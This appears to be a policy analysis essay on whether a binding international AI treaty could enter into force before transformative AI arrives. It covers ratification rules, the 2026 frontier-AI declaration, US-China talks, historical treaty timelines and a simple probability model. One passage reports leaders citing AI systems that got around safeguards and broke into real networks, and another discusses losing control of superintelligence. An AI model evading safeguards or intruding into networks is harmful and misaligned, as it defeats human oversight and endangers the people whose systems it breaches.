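Five signatories have to ratify the convention, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. According to LexBlog, three more months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council. So the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the 15 Council members that have signed. Even if all four came in December 2026, it would not enter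 into force until 1 April 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) presents international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Signing improves a government's reputation immediately, whereas ratifying can require a vote in parliament and new laws. Once the convention is in force, its members would also meet regularly to interpret it and monitor compliance. A government may not want that if its competitors have accepted nothing similar. The EU could move first because it already had its own detailed law.

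A forecasting question that asks only whether a binding AI treaty will be in force by 2028 could therefore resolve "yes" because Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Ukraine had ratified this one, even though their ratifications would have almost no effect on how American or Chinese companies train their models.

### Where diplomacy stands

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration on frontier AI. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it. There are two fewer countries than leaders because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some reports mistakenly gave the total as 22 countries.

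Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes three requests. The leaders want companies to test advanced models before deployment and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The requests are not binding, and the leaders did not say what the thresholds should be. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

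The organisers deliberately didn't ask for a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but he left the form open so that governments wary of the UN might still join. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that Finland was also among the governments and companies that pledged in Paris in November to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents. That was another pledge, and it brings the world no closer to a treaty in the legal sense.

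The main obstacle is the United States. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published that week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His term runs until January 2029. If he doesn't change his mind, a treaty that needs American ratification could hardly be in force before about 2030, because his successor would have to negotiate it and win over the Senate.

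Trump is more open to dealing with China directly. At a summit in Washington in September, he and President Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026) points out a weakness in the incident channel: the telephone hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but the US and China have no shared definition of an AI incident.

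It's unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, but press accounts of the visit mention no separate session of the dialogue, no list of participants and no agreed text. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November. The leaders' conversation may count as an "exchange", but it isn't evidence that technical work has begun.

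The main result was an oral understanding about weapons. In an interview after the trip, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only major operations, which is a much smaller commitment. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The leaders could have written it down, because Trump, Xi and Russia's president released a joint declaration on nuclear risks the same day.

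Xi's own account was more general. He called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far the two governments have discussed how armies use AI and how to warn each other of accidents, but they have not agreed to any limits on what companies may build.

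### How long treaties take

Earlier treaties on dangerous technologies give a rough idea of how long one on AI might take. The times in this table start from when an official body began work on the treaty itself.

| Treaty | Formal talks begin | Opens for signature | In force | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
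| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 | Over 32 so far |

The median time to entry into force is about five years, but it depends heavily on the start date. Ireland first proposed a non-proliferation agreement at the UN in 1958, and counting from then makes the wait more than eleven years instead of 4.5. Governments began work on an ozone convention in 1982, seven years before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and chemical weapons were on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks by 1968. With these earlier dates, the median rises to about eleven years.

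The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the text of the Partial Test Ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The final talks were quick because only three governments had to agree and because they left out the hardest part, a ban on underground tests. Tests in the atmosphere release fallout that other countries can detect, but the three governments couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests.

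Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had several advantages. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, a few large companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were expected soon. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive.

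The treaties that took longer required more of governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into private chemical plants, which governments wouldn't accept until the Cold War ended. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These include the US, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and China, which hasn't ratified it either.

An AI treaty would share one advantage with the Partial Test Ban, because an agreement between two governments would cover most of the leading developers. In other ways it looks more like the treaties that took longer. A training run is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, because outsiders can see a large data centre but not what the company is training in it. And a government that thinks advanced AI will decide who is most powerful has no substitute for it. "Whoever wins SI wins,"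 Trump said the day after he returned from Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Every treaty in the table also came years after the technology it governs. The Partial Test Ban followed the first nuclear explosion by 18 years. States have sometimes acted earlier. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and blinding laser weapons in 1995, but neither ban made anyone give up a product worth billions of dollars.

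The table is also a biased sample, since four of its five treaties are well known because they succeeded. It leaves out the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. It also leaves out a proposed treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, which still has no text although negotiators agreed a mandate in 1995, and the talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for over a decade.

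Suppose governments begin ten efforts to negotiate a treaty. Five succeed, after 2, 4, 5, 11 and 17 years, and five never do. Three of the ten produce a treaty within five years, so a forecaster at the start should have given that outcome a 30% chance. Counting only the successes gives a median of five years, which would wrongly suggest a 50% chance.

### A simple race

A small model can turn two uncertain dates into a chance that one comes before the other. Assume that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes, that a treaty does too, and that neither affects the other. If the median wait is a years for AI and b years for a treaty, their rates are ln 2/a and ln 2/b. Whenever one of the two events happens, the chance that it is AI equals AI's share of the combined rate:

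P(AI first) = (ln 2/a) / (ln 2/a + ln 2/b) = b / (a + b)

Assume the median wait for a treaty is 16 years, which could mean five years before formal talks begin and eleven for the talks and ratification. If the median wait for AI is eight years, or until late 2034, the chance that AI comes first is 16/24, or 67%. If it is 24 years, or until about 2050, the chance is 16/40, or 40%. The LEAP experts gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

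| Median wait for AI | Treaty median 8 years | Treaty median 16 years | Treaty median 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 8 years | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 24 years | 25% | 40% | 57% |

A constant yearly chance is unrealistic for treaties. With a median of 16 years, the model gives a treaty about a 4% chance of entering into force in the first year, which is far too high when nobody is negotiating one. If a treaty is instead impossible for four years and has a constant chance after that, with the same overall median, the chance that AI comes first rises only from 67% to 72% in the faster case and from 40% to 41% in the slower one.

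The chance that governments never conclude a treaty matters much more. Suppose that chance is 30%, and that the 16-year median applies only if they do conclude one. If AI arrives eventually, the chance that it comes first is 0.3 + 0.7 × 67% ≈ 77% in the faster case and 0.3 + 0.7 × 40% = 58% in the slower one. For someone who expects AI around 2050, accounting for failed negotiations can therefore change the answer from "probably not" to "probably".

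The model also treats the arrival of AI as a single date. Most published dates are for AGI, and large economic effects could follow years later. For a treaty meant to control how companies build such systems, the AGI date is the relevant one, because the systems will already exist by the time the economy has changed.

### Why the two events affect each other

The weakest assumption is that the two events are independent. More capable AI tends to cause more serious incidents, and incidents pressure governments to act. The leaders who signed September's declaration cited recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real networks. Nuclear diplomacy sped up after the Cuban missile crisis for a similar reason.

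The model can be extended to include a major incident that makes a treaty more likely. The median waits start at eight years for AI, 16 for a treaty and four for the incident. After the incident, the median wait for a treaty falls to four years. This lowers the chance that AI comes first from 67% to 48%. If the incident also leads governments to slow development, so that the median remaining wait for AI doubles to 16 years, the chance falls to 40%. The inputs are invented, but the results show that a forecaster's view of how governments would react to an accident can matter as much as the AI date.

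Negotiations can slow or speed up AI development before any treaty is in force. Governments might agree to a pause while they talk, or companies might hurry to finish their largest projects before the limits apply. In 1962, the year before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

Rivalry makes transformative AI more likely to arrive before a binding treaty, because a government that fears falling behind spends more on AI and is less willing to accept limits. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. After the meeting, Bessent argued that staying ahead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

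### What forecasters have said about the order

No major survey or tournament seems to have asked directly whether transformative AI or a binding treaty will come first. The closest forecasts cover only one half of the question.

Two officials who work on international rules are pessimistic about treaties. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports from a UN summit in July that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE called a treaty before the next UN dialogue on AI, in 2027, "difficult". Neither gave a probability. Both spoke before the September declaration, which did not change the American position.

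*AI 2027* implies that transformative AI would arrive well before a binding treaty. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives a few months after American officials begin to sketch a treaty.

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts, made in November, imply something similar. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI matching top human experts will arrive before 2028. The fastest treaty in the table took 25 months from its first formal talks to entry into force, so a treaty that meets the strict standard is practically impossible by then. If the forecasts are right, the chance that such AI comes first is therefore at least 35% to 65%, before counting later years. But they assume that no government slows AI down, so they leave out one way a treaty could come first.

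### Ban the most dangerous systems

Advocates of a prohibition argue that losing control of superintelligent AI could be permanent. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that it is hard to imagine people controlling something a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang did not ask for a ban, but the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Most laws can be corrected after something goes wrong, but if a loss of control would be permanent, a treaty on superintelligence would have to take effect before it happens.

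A ban also has practical advantages over more detailed rules. Inspectors only have to look for training runs above a certain size, without judging how dangerous the resulting models are. And if both countries stop, neither falls behind, which addresses the fear that keeps them racing.

The difficulty is deciding what a treaty should restrict. A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, but algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient every year, after four years a developer who stays under the limit can train a model that would have taken 81 times (3⁴) as much computation when the treaty began. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, much as members of the Montreal Protocol have tightened theirs. A ban on superintelligence itself avoids that problem but needs a definition that both governments' inspectors can apply. It also needs the consent of an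 American president, and the current one has rejected much weaker restrictions.

### Set thresholds and verify them

The September declaration suggests a more conditional arrangement, in which governments would meet and possibly act once AI crosses a defined threshold. Its main attraction is that people who disagree about timelines can all accept it. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 loses little by agreeing to restrictions that apply only if, for example, AI can carry out most AI research by itself, because they don't expect that to happen for decades. Governments also wouldn't have to give up today's AI products.

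Governments could set up a body that tests models before there is a treaty, let it gain experience and make its work binding later. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on it for inspections. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States and China expect to share best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, which would be a modest start.

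Thresholds depend on accurate measurement, and METR already struggles to measure the best models. Testing before deployment would also miss a model that a company uses only internally. To detect such models, inspectors would need access to unreleased models and internal records, which is closer to the chemical weapons inspections that took 17 years than to anything in the Partial Test Ban.

### Start with national law

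Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and by holding developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

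The best argument for this view is that few companies are involved. Most of the leading ones are American, so one country's law would cover them without other countries' consent. National laws can also affect companies abroad. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI developers, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Similar trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol spread.

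National laws could also make a treaty easier, as the EU showed when it ratified the Council of Europe convention first, so the two are only partly alternatives. But Congress has passed no binding federal law on AI safety, and the EU has postponed central parts of its own Act. The main purpose of a treaty is also to reassure governments about what their rivals are doing in secret, which national laws can't do.

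### Doubts about the need for a treaty

Some critics doubt that transformative AI is close. The LEAP experts' dates and the weak performance of current systems on messy real work support them. On this view, a treaty written now would probably regulate the wrong things, much as the first draft of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models. Attention to distant catastrophes may also draw effort away from reducing existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

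The usual answer is to agree on a general framework first and add specific rules as the technology becomes clearer. States did this with ozone, signing a convention with few obligations in 1985 and adding the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Council of Europe's AI convention also provides for later instruments. This answer is fairly convincing for someone who expects transformative AI around 2050, because there would be time for a second step, but it's much weaker if transformative AI is a few years away.

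Other critics accept that AI may be dangerous but think a treaty is the wrong tool, because a country that keeps its promises could lose its lead to one that cheats. Countries with less advanced AI worry that the leading countries will write rules that preserve their advantage, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five nuclear powers it recognised. India has argued for years that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities, and it did not join the September declaration.

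Technical standards are the most developed alternative to a treaty. The ITU adopted one for benchmarking foundation models in March 2025, and no parliament had to ratify it. Bilel Jamoussi, an ITU official, calls standards the most practical starting point for cooperation. Both American and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to follow them, and Philippe Metzger, who heads another standards organisation, says they give companies access to markets. A company that believed it was months from AGI might care much less about market access, and a voluntary standard couldn't stop it.
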